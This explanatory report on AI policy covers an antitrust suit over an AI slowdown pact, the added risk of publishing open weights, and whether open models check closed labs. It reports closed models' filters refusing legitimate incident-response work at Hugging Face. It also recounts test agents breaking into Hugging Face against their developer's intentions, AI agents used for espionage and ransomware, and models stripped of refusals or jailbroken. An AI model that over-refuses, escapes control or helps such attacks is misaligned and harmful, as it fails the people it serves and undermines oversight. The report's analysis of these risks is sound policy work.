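Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots brought the first lawsuit on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (as xAI is also known) for triple damages and an order to stop. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance, and cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They accept that AI development needs to slow for safety and, according to Fortune's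 *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Altman's support for pacing isn't obviously a commitment to it, the companies have hardly slowed, and courts don't treat parallel behaviour alone as a conspiracy. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks. The only ruling so far appears to be a procedural one, in which a judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

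Lawyers disagree about how antitrust law applies to such agreements, a question the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to its contributors. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the laboratories had created their own problem through their choice of words. He said they could have described their work as developing safety procedures together and let slower releases follow. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run. He thinks the ancillary restraints doctrine, which allows restrictions that a legitimate collaboration needs, would protect them.

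Companies can also break European competition law by agreeing not to improve a product, even if they don't fix its price. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they had worked together on technology for cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The comparison is imperfect because their agreement kept cars dirtier, while a slowdown is meant to make AI safer.

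### Joint action against open-weight rivals

Signatories might also try to restrain developers who haven't signed, for example by agreeing not to host their models. That could amount to a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with a rival. Courts are most likely to treat a boycott as illegal per se if the group controls something the rival needs. Google, for example, sells access to open-weight models through its cloud service and also competes with them. It could decide alone to drop one, but agreeing with OpenAI and Anthropic to do so would carry a much larger legal risk. Companies therefore can't safely copy the trade restrictions that governments used to support the Montreal Protocol.

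A safety standard can exclude a rival too. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a private standards body's meeting to vote down plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that the steel makers were not immune from an antitrust suit. If the signatories' standard required developers to monitor every copy of a model, no open-weight developer could meet it. The signatories would need good evidence that safety required the rule. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to check such agreements for exclusionary effects.

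The laboratories have more freedom to ask the government for restrictions on open-weight models, because antitrust law generally exempts joint lobbying. They can probably also warn one another about fake accounts used for distillation, as long as each decides for itself which customers to refuse.

### Safe harbours and the government's role

Existing protections cover shared research and information much better than a slowdown. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under a contract by the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the partners notify the government. Laboratories could probably use it to design safety tests together. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products, so Felstead thinks it may not cover a development pause. He suggests amending it to allow transparent,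 time-limited pauses tied to specific dangers.

Another model is cybersecurity, where the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about threats, and Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law in 2015. Several experts cited the 2014 statement as a sign that AI laboratories need no waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Mondaq cautions that the statement doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

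Until December 2024 the two agencies also had guidelines with "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20 per cent or less, and another covered research collaborations that left at least three independent rival efforts. The agencies are now asking the public about new guidance, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*, and the International Center for Law & Economics wants them to restore the 20 per cent zone. Felstead doubts that such zones would help the frontier laboratories. Small open-weight developers might well fit within them, and could then share the cost of safety testing.

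Official guidance would reassure the laboratories without fully protecting them, because private plaintiffs could still sue. Informal encouragement would protect them even less. In the *Socony-Vacuum* case of 1940, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme, but the Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress hadn't authorised the scheme. A president's signature on an accord would therefore not legalise a private agreement on the pace of AI development. A law requiring the slowdown would remove the antitrust problem and stop American companies from leaving the agreement, though in practice it couldn't bind most of the Chinese developers that haven't joined.

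The companies have given conflicting accounts of what they want. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while Lehane saw no need for one. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety. He said any laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting".

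### The charge that pacing protects incumbents

The phrase "moat-digging" comes from FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said, speaking for himself, that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time were asking for protection from new competitors. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies have raised similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, said Amodei had thought a lot about how to control AI but not at all about how to control the regulators who would have power over it.

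Other critics think open-weight models are the real target. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models because those companies' cheaper open models threaten his business. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of making the case for stopping open source.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He concedes that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition" but says this has never been his goal. He tells Baker that people outside Silicon Valley often see regulation as a limit on corporate power, and that equating it with regulatory capture is too simple. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. However, the suspicion is easier to understand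 because Amodei had promised in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The likely effects of Amodei's package are a better guide to whom it would help than commercial interests, which nearly all the critics have too. Cohere competes with Anthropic, and Chinese state newspapers have a national industry to defend. A slowdown that applied only to the strongest models would help challengers catch up, so by itself it would be a poor way to protect an incumbent. But the package also includes tighter chip controls and action against distillation, which Amodei expects to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years, so Chinese open-weight developers have good reason to think the whole package would hurt them. Small American developers have more reason to worry about the fixed cost of audits, unless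 they are exempt.

Pacing could also make the leaders richer. Training a new model is very expensive, and much of the return comes from customers who would otherwise use another laboratory's model. If the leaders all slowed down and no outsider could catch up, they could spend less on training and keep selling what they had. In the worked example, those savings would bring the cost of restraint below 3.5, possibly below zero, and members would keep the agreement even if they cared nothing about safety. Cheap open-weight models make this harder, because customers can switch to them if the leaders stop improving. This competition makes a sincere slowdown more expensive, but it also protects against a cartel posing as a safety agreement.

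## How does publishing the weights change the risk?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses most of its ways to limit harm, and anyone can inspect, adapt and run the model. The added risk depends mainly on what the model can do and which models people could already download.

### What the developer gives up

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take back weights it has already published. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on open weights in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They note that sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model's files, which stops many casual users. A determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. An error in assessing a model before release is therefore more serious if the model is open,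 because the developer can still restrict a closed model after release.

Developers can reduce the chance of such an error by releasing a model in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai offered wider access through its own service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, so this is partly the company's own account. The early stages give testers time to find problems, but a developer still can't recall the weights after publishing them.

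After publishing the weights, the developer also can no longer see how people use the model. A closed service can put hidden marks in its text or images that help others recognise the output as AI-generated, but people who run their own copy of an open-weight model can leave the marks out.

Removing the refusals from one of the largest models takes expensive machines and considerable skill, so Tse and colleagues think the direct danger from these models comes mostly from well-resourced groups. But one such group could publish its altered version for anyone to use. Further training on harmless data also sometimes weakens refusals by accident, and a company that adapts a model to its own documents may not notice the change.

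A fix reaches downloaded copies of a model only if their owners install the corrected version. Products built on the old version keep the flaw, and if many products share one base model, they may all fail in the same way. According to Bengio and colleagues, attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

### What everyone else gains

Supporters of open weights see some of these losses as advantages. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), they consider it a strength that no single company can control who uses a model or how. Open weights also have safety benefits.

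With the weights, outside researchers can check a developer's claims and repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same model. They can also test how the model behaves after someone has altered it, which gives a much better idea of the worst case than querying a hosted service. Some safety research, including work on what a model's internal calculations represent, requires the weights. A closed laboratory's staff can do this research on their own models, but most academics can't.

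The companies that defended open weights in July were only partly right to compare this scrutiny to open-source software, where thousands of people can read the code and find errors. Hindustan Times points out that a programmer can read source code line by line, but weights are the finished product of training and don't show the training data or method. Outsiders can test the model thoroughly and still not know why it behaves as it does.

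Open weights also let people run and adapt models themselves. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to an outside company. A village clinic with an unreliable internet connection can use a small one, and researchers can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Many of these uses don't need a frontier model. Bengio and colleagues conclude that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

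### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

The second term, which is easy to forget, includes harm that people could do with search engines, textbooks, older open models, and closed models whose safeguards they get around.

Publishing a model's weights adds almost no risk if people can already download several models that are at least as good. The published model may be fully capable of helping a fraudster, and its developer can't recall it, but the fraudster already has equally good models. It might add a little risk if it were much cheaper to run or easier to adapt than those models.

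The answer changes for the first downloadable model to cross a dangerous threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. Closed models may have reached the threshold already, but their users face filters and monitoring. Publication removes those barriers for everyone. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the expected harm is 2 units a year while the capability exists only behind closed services, and 12 once anyone can download it. If a developer publishes six months before anybody else would have, the release adds:

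(12 − 2) × 0.5 = 5 units

A second developer that later publishes an equally capable model adds almost no further harm. The harm a release adds also depends on how well closed services prevent misuse. If they prevent it so poorly that the harm is already 8 units a year, the first release adds only 2.

Developers can use this reasoning as an excuse, because any of them can claim that a rival would have published a similar model next month, and nobody can check. Small increases can also add up. If each of ten releases is 5 per cent more capable than the best model already available, each looks minor, but the tenth is 63 per cent more capable than the model people started with. Bengio and colleagues and the OpenAI researchers whose study comes next both warn about this. Limiting the total level of danger, rather than comparing each release with the latest open model, would prevent it.

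Tse and colleagues also take society's defences into account. A capability that is intolerable today may become acceptable once companies have fixed their software or DNA suppliers have begun screening orders properly.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing who could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers trained the model to stop refusing, after which it complied with nearly all unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and, separately, in hacking.

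The biology training had a substantial effect. The altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 on one of OpenAI's tests, but lower on the others. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open R1-0528 with a web browser.

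The hacking training hardly helped. In simulated computer networks, every version of the model failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. It mostly made general mistakes, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, and more hacking practice did not fix them.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Its safety advisers concluded that the altered gpt-oss did not reach that level either, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore expected the release to add little risk, and went ahead.

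OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release, although it brought in SecureBio and published the weaknesses of its method. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they underestimated what those models could do. Correcting for this would make the marginal risk of gpt-oss smaller still. However, the training sets were small and the tools basic, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. Another weakness is that most of the tests asked questions about laboratory work, and answering those correctly is much easier than doing the work.

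The reassuring result doesn't apply to newer models such as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level if progress continued. But any developer could use the method before a release, and it is more useful than testing whether the unaltered model refuses harmful requests.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Safeguards that developers add after training are fragile because the model usually keeps the underlying knowledge, and further training can bring it out again. Developers can instead avoid teaching the model that knowledge.

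O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with several models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from all the text, and for others they filtered out documents that might contain knowledge related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did no worse in unrelated subjects.

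The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using up to 300 million tokens over 10,000 training steps. Attackers can typically undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, and further training on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either.

However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a document. The researchers found that a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, made this harder. No combination of safeguards they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps of retraining is not many, since each attack took about 17 hours on two chips. They think a real attacker would have more trouble finding good training material, because even the harmless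 substitute used in such research, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering might also work less well for Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many weights as these models. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from related science. OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It cut several biology datasets roughly in half, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such cut. The two results may be compatible, since halving the material is much milder than removing it, but OpenAI's result suggests that light filtering achieves little.

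Later research has tried to confine selected capabilities to separate parts of a model during training, so that the developer can leave those parts out of the published version. Tse and colleagues report that this has so far worked only at small scale. They add that researchers can't yet reliably tell which training texts produce which capabilities. This problem is probably harder to overcome for hacking than for biology, because a model learns much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary programming, which developers want it to be good at.

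### How well closed models' safeguards hold

A fair comparison is between an open model after tampering and a closed model whose safeguards sometimes fail. Closed models can be jailbroken, meaning that a prompt gets them to answer a request they should refuse. Bengio's team reported in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Closed models therefore already give skilled attackers some help, which reduces the marginal risk of an open release.

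The provider of a closed model can notice attempts to bypass its refusals and fix the weakness, but once somebody has removed the refusals from a copy of an open-weight model, that copy stays altered.

Government testers have found large differences between developers too. In September 2025 CAISI used a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's R1-0528, which then complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These models are old now, and the test covered only the versions their developers released. It shows how much effort each developer had put into refusals, but not how long those refusals would survive tampering. DeepSeek could have stopped casual misuse by making its model much harder to trick, but a skilled user could still have removed the refusals.

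Thieves can also steal the weights of closed models. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers, such as hostile states. A thief who took the best closed model would probably have something more dangerous than any open one and could remove its safeguards just as easily, while honest researchers would get none of the benefits of publication. The safety of a closed model therefore depends on its developer's security, which outsiders generally can't inspect.

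### Which harms people have already seen

The best-documented cases of serious misuse involve closed models. Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* reports Anthropic's disclosure that state-linked attackers had used Claude for espionage with limited human direction. Claude looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, broke in, collected passwords and copied data, though people were involved at several stages.

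In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, which it called the first known ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from beginning to end. The agent stole credentials, moved between systems and encrypted a database. Shivam does not say whether the agent's model was open or closed, so the case does not help compare the two.

Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and intimate images made without the subject's consent. Bengio and colleagues consider these harms well documented, although there is little systematic data on how common they are.

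Closed models may appear more often in misuse reports only because their providers can see misuse and disclose it. Criminals who run a downloaded model on their own machine leave no record with a provider, so the small number of known cases involving open models is weak evidence that these models are safe.

The evidence on the most serious dangers comes from tests and forecasts. Epoch's researchers built the Firefox attacks with GLM-5.3 as an experiment, and a pandemic started with the help of a downloaded model is still a projection. OpenAI's study made such a pandemic seem less likely for one model in 2025, but nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question for today's models.

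### Loss of control inside a laboratory

Publishing a model's weights gives more people who want to do harm the chance to misuse it. Loss of control is a separate risk, in which the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were closed models that OpenAI was testing, and keeping their weights private did not prevent the break-in. Better containment during testing might have, whether or not OpenAI meant to publish the models.

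Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their risk assessment because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. This is reasonable for accidents inside a laboratory, which can occur long before anyone decides whether to publish, but less convincing for what happens after release. If a published model tended to evade monitoring, thousands of people could be running it, many without any monitoring, and nobody could switch off every copy. But independent researchers would also be more likely to discover the tendency. There is little evidence on which effect would be larger, and a developer of open models helped to write the framework, so the omission deserves some scepticism.

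The AI Kill Switch Act, a July bill from US Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large providers to be able to shut down a model in a crisis. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that an open-weight model can't have a kill switch, and that the bill in effect exempts such models because it covers only hosted ones.

### Whether testing can make open models safe

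Mowshowitz headed one section of the newsletter "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". Discussing the FRONTIER Act, he argues that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks if it also lets anyone publish any model they like, whatever the government decides. If he is right, developers can use tests to decide when to withhold an open model, but testing can't make the model safe to publish.

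OpenAI easily removed gpt-oss's refusals, which supports his claim. The filtering experiments are a partial counterexample, because an attacker can't quickly restore knowledge that a model never had, but so far they cover only one field and small models. His claim therefore seems too absolute for biology, but it describes the current situation in hacking fairly well.

Amodei is more optimistic about testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout from the industry's campaign for open weights. Amodei explained the company's reasons in a July post for Anthropic. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military domination or repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to this, since the most dangerous model might be one a state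 trained secretly for its army.

His secondary fear is of cyberattacks, biological attacks and badly aligned models. He thinks open-weight models "potentially present a higher risk" than closed ones in these areas. Banning American companies from using them would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. He would instead require the same safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and use the results to judge whether openness adds danger. He writes that the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

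An open model tested with its refusals removed could fail the same tests that an equally capable closed model passes because its filters work. This could happen even if no rule mentioned openness.

The companies behind July's open letter in favour of open weights take a third view, that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Three days after the letter, Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, in which Microsoft, IBM and more than 30 other companies share security tools. Its main example is the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Nvidia, closed AI services blocked part of the investigators' work because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then reportedly ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions.

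Nvidia profits when more organisations run their own models, but the example still shows that a filter can obstruct the people it is meant to protect. A closed provider could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance, but that would not help teams that had never applied or were unwilling to send confidential records to an outside company during an attack.

Amodei replies that wide access seems at least as likely to favour attackers, and that nobody should assume otherwise before testing. His strongest example is biology, where he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years to organise even in the best case. Defenders fare better in software, because a company can fix a flaw and send the patch to millions of computers within days. But attackers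 can still study the patch and attack computers that have not yet installed it, as Epoch's work with Firefox showed.

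## Do open-weight models check the power of closed laboratories?

Some supporters of open weights think the main danger of AI is that too few people will control it. They see open-weight models as a counterweight to the closed laboratories, so they worry that a safety agreement could do harm by restricting them. Their argument has four premises:

1. A few closed laboratories could gain economic or political power over everyone who depends on their models.
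2. Open-weight models give users, companies and governments an alternative.
3. The alternative is good enough to restrain the laboratories.
4. A safety agreement that restricted open-weight models would remove the restraint.

The third premise needs the most care because there are several things a laboratory might be restrained from doing: overcharging, refusing or withdrawing service, hiding what its models do, or getting so far ahead that nobody could resist it. An open-weight model several months behind the frontier is fairly good protection against overcharging and loss of service, but poor protection against concealment or such a lead.

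### The July letter and the alliance

The best-known version of the argument is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July to American policymakers. Its signatories argue that open weights increase competition among models, cloud services, chipmakers and applications, and that they free customers from dependence on one supplier. They warn that a few closed models would become "single points of failure". They also admit that developers lose control of published weights and that altered copies are hard to trace. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

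About 25 companies signed the letter at first, and Microsoft counted more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). The Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either, although thezvi thinks the letter was a response to a possible American ban on Chinese open models.

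NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* lists more than 100 founding partners of the alliance that followed the letter and asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Google and OpenAI did not join. Shivam points out that the alliance asks members to contribute research and code, which demands more than signing a letter.

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has taken over this debate. The table shows the main companies' positions and interests.

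| Company | Signed the letter | Joined the alliance | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Sells the chips that open models run on |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | Yes | Rent out computers for running open models, but also own stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Runs the main library of open models |
| SpaceXAI | Yes, as SpaceX | Yes | Sells access to Grok, but says it will publish weights |
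| Meta | Yes | No | Lives on advertising, so cheap AI hurts its rivals more |
| Google | Yes | No | Sells access to Gemini, and also hosts open models |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Sells access to closed models |
| Anthropic | No | No | Sells access to closed models |

Every company in the table except OpenAI has something obvious to gain from its position. OpenAI signed a letter supporting products that compete with its own, though the letter doesn't oblige it to publish anything.

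### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg has made the most general case against concentrated control of AI. Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) summarises his Wall Street Journal article of 28 July, in which he asked who will have access to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. He returned to the subject in the Financial Times a day later, according to Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026). He warned that AI might end up in the hands of a few groups and argued that banning Chinese models would not work. He also raised "regulatory capture" in connection with the White House's testing programme, and doubted that the frontier laboratories wanted any open model to succeed.

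In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even with a bad case, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and business, and concludes that safety comes from a balance of power.

The example works only if all the lawyers are equally good. If open models lag behind closed ones, the richest litigant has a newer model than everyone else and, with more chips, can run a thousand copies of it on the case. Much of the access Zuckerberg promises would also come through Meta's free service, which Meta could change or withdraw. His essay is therefore a better argument for cheap access than for open weights.

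The newsletter Platformer objects that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a question of who has power, when it is also a question of whether people can control the systems at all. This criticism is fair, because nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, so spreading power among more companies would not have prevented the attack.

### Sovereignty

Governments worry about depending on a foreign supplier. One staff writer in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* thought the passages on inclusiveness and solidarity in Xi Jinping's July speech were aimed at developing countries that China wants as partners. Another had learned that a Chinese company was helping Kazakhstan build its own national AI. China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026) argues that Amodei's talk of security protects a closed-source monopoly. China has its own interest in openness. Alberto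 explains in *White House's Response to China Lacks Confidence in America* that China can accept less income from its models if they spread Chinese technical standards and become the default abroad.

Several large European companies signed the July letter, including Mistral, SAP, Siemens and Nokia. Il Foglio notes that the EU's AI Act governs which models enter the European market, while Washington decides whether to restrict open weights or slow development. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that a country is sovereign in technology only if it can run models on its own hardware. Open weights make that possible for existing models, but a European company that builds on Kimi K3 still needs Moonshot or someone else to publish a successor.

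### Prices

An open model limits what a closed laboratory can charge:

highest price for the closed model = price of the open model + value of the closed model's better results

Suppose completing a task is worth $10 to a customer. An open model succeeds 80 per cent of the time and costs $1 a try, while a closed model succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The higher success rate is worth an extra $1 a try, so the closed laboratory can charge at most $2. On a harder task, also worth $10, that the open model never completes and the closed model completes half the time, the laboratory can charge up to $5, the full expected value of a try. An open model therefore holds down prices only for work that doesn't require a frontier model.

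Open models are on average six times cheaper than equivalent closed ones, according to a study by the economist Frank Nagle cited in the Financial Times' *Open source could pop the AI bubble*. Such a difference could hardly last if customers saw the two as interchangeable, so many of them must value something else about the closed services or find it hard to switch. China Daily reports that Chinese models account for more than half of the tokens American companies use through OpenRouter. But OpenRouter exists to make switching between models easy, so its customers probably care more about price than most.

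Most of the money still goes to the top AI developers. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Closed models can also push prices down. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta set a low price for its closed Muse Spark 1.1 and that Zuckerberg complained of rivals' "very high margins". Meta, like Google, can cover its losses with advertising. While the closed laboratories compete this hard with each other, open models add useful competition but are not the only thing holding prices down.

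### Refusal and withdrawal

Open weights give the best protection against refusal, because nobody can stop a user from running a model they have already downloaded. The model only has to be good enough for the job. Supporters usually cite Hugging Face's response to the July break-in, but several accounts of the case go beyond what the company reported.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort through alerts, noticed the intrusion. Staff then tried to analyse the log with commercial frontier models, but the models' filters blocked them because the log was full of real attack commands. With GLM-5.2, staff took hours rather than days to work out the order of events, find which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They ran the model on the company's machines, so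 the attacker's data and the credentials never left the company.

Fortune (2026), citing a later Hugging Face account, reported that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused "a large part" of the work. The services were therefore available, but their filters blocked these requests.

Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with analyzing the attack. It lists the repairs separately and doesn't name the model that detected the attack. Nvidia claims that GLM-5.2 also helped contain the intrusion, and Zuckerberg claims that companies such as Hugging Face used open models to patch vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) and Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) credited GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack.

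The case shows that an open model behind the frontier can do valuable defensive work that closed services refuse. The model did this even though the attackers included an unreleased OpenAI model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the case doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could have stopped the attack. Nor does it show that a laboratory abused its power, since the filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face wrote that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

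Users can also lose a service for political reasons. In the summer, a government export-control order made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable. Zvi writes in *The Once And Future Fable #4* that even the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos and that the order made allies doubt American suppliers. A downloaded model protects its users from being cut off by either a government or a laboratory, though an older open model could not have replaced Fable 5 for the hardest work.

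Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is especially worried about this kind of exclusion. According to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, he fears that people will become second-, third- or fourth-class citizens whose access to models depends on their credentials and nationality. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only open weights let an AI truly belong to its user, but accepts that they also make it impossible to keep criminals from using the models.

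### Secrecy

Outsiders can study an open model thoroughly and still learn little about what a closed laboratory is doing. Examining every weight of GLM-5.2 would have taught them nothing about how OpenAI's unreleased model behaved in July, because they needed OpenAI's own records to learn that.

Open-weight models also have some indirect benefits. Researchers can develop tests on them and then ask closed laboratories to run those tests. Open models also show what AI can do. If anyone can download a model that builds working attacks on Firefox, a laboratory with a stronger model can't plausibly claim that such attacks are beyond AI.

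The July letter goes further, claiming that wide examination helps people develop safeguards. Anthropic disagrees that it necessarily does, although Amodei's post mentions promising work with the company AE Studio on training methods that could make open models safer. Neither benefit shows what a laboratory's internal models can do, whereas embedded evaluators could find this out directly.

### A decisive lead

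A decisive lead is one so large that nobody else can resist what the leader chooses to do. Buterin explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that whether a model six months behind can prevent such a lead depends on how AI capabilities grow. If everyone's capabilities grow exponentially, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio increases.

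Suppose that capabilities double every six months. A leader six months ahead is then always twice as capable as its follower. Now suppose instead that growth keeps accelerating towards a point at which it would become infinite. (Real growth would have to slow down before then.) If a developer's capability is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of months it has left before that point, the follower has m + 6 months left and:

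leader's advantage = (m + 6) / m

With 24 months left, the leader is only 1.25 times as capable as the open model. With six months left it is twice as capable, and with one month left, seven times. The lag is still six months, but the open model has become almost useless as a check on the leader. A sudden discovery by the leader would be worse still. Nobody knows which kind of growth AI will follow, so it would be rash to rely on a model six months behind.

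The real gap between open and closed models is also larger when a laboratory keeps its best model for internal use. Customers can't punish the laboratory by switching away from a model it never sold them. According to Zvi's post, taking Fable 5 off the market did not slow development and probably sped it up a little by freeing resources. A more capable version of Mythos finished training before Fable returned to the market.

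Open models do put some pressure on a laboratory that sells an older model while holding back a better one. The laboratory has to pay for its research, and cheap open models reduce what it can earn from the older product. But it may respond by training its next model sooner, so the competition that holds down its prices also encourages the race that a pacing agreement is supposed to slow.

A lead for closed models can sometimes benefit everyone, because it gives defenders time before a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone. An open model that kept level with the frontier would remove that time. In early December, eight companies and the US government urged organisations to move quickly to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. thezvi links this to recent cryptographic advances and warns that AI will gain other abilities nobody foresaw, some of which could be terrifying,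 especially if American closed models did not have a large lead.

### Buterin's case against a small coalition

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has defended a strategy he calls "plan C", in which the more careful companies try to build a large lead. When AI becomes really dangerous, they would stop and use their lead to make one system safe. They would release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

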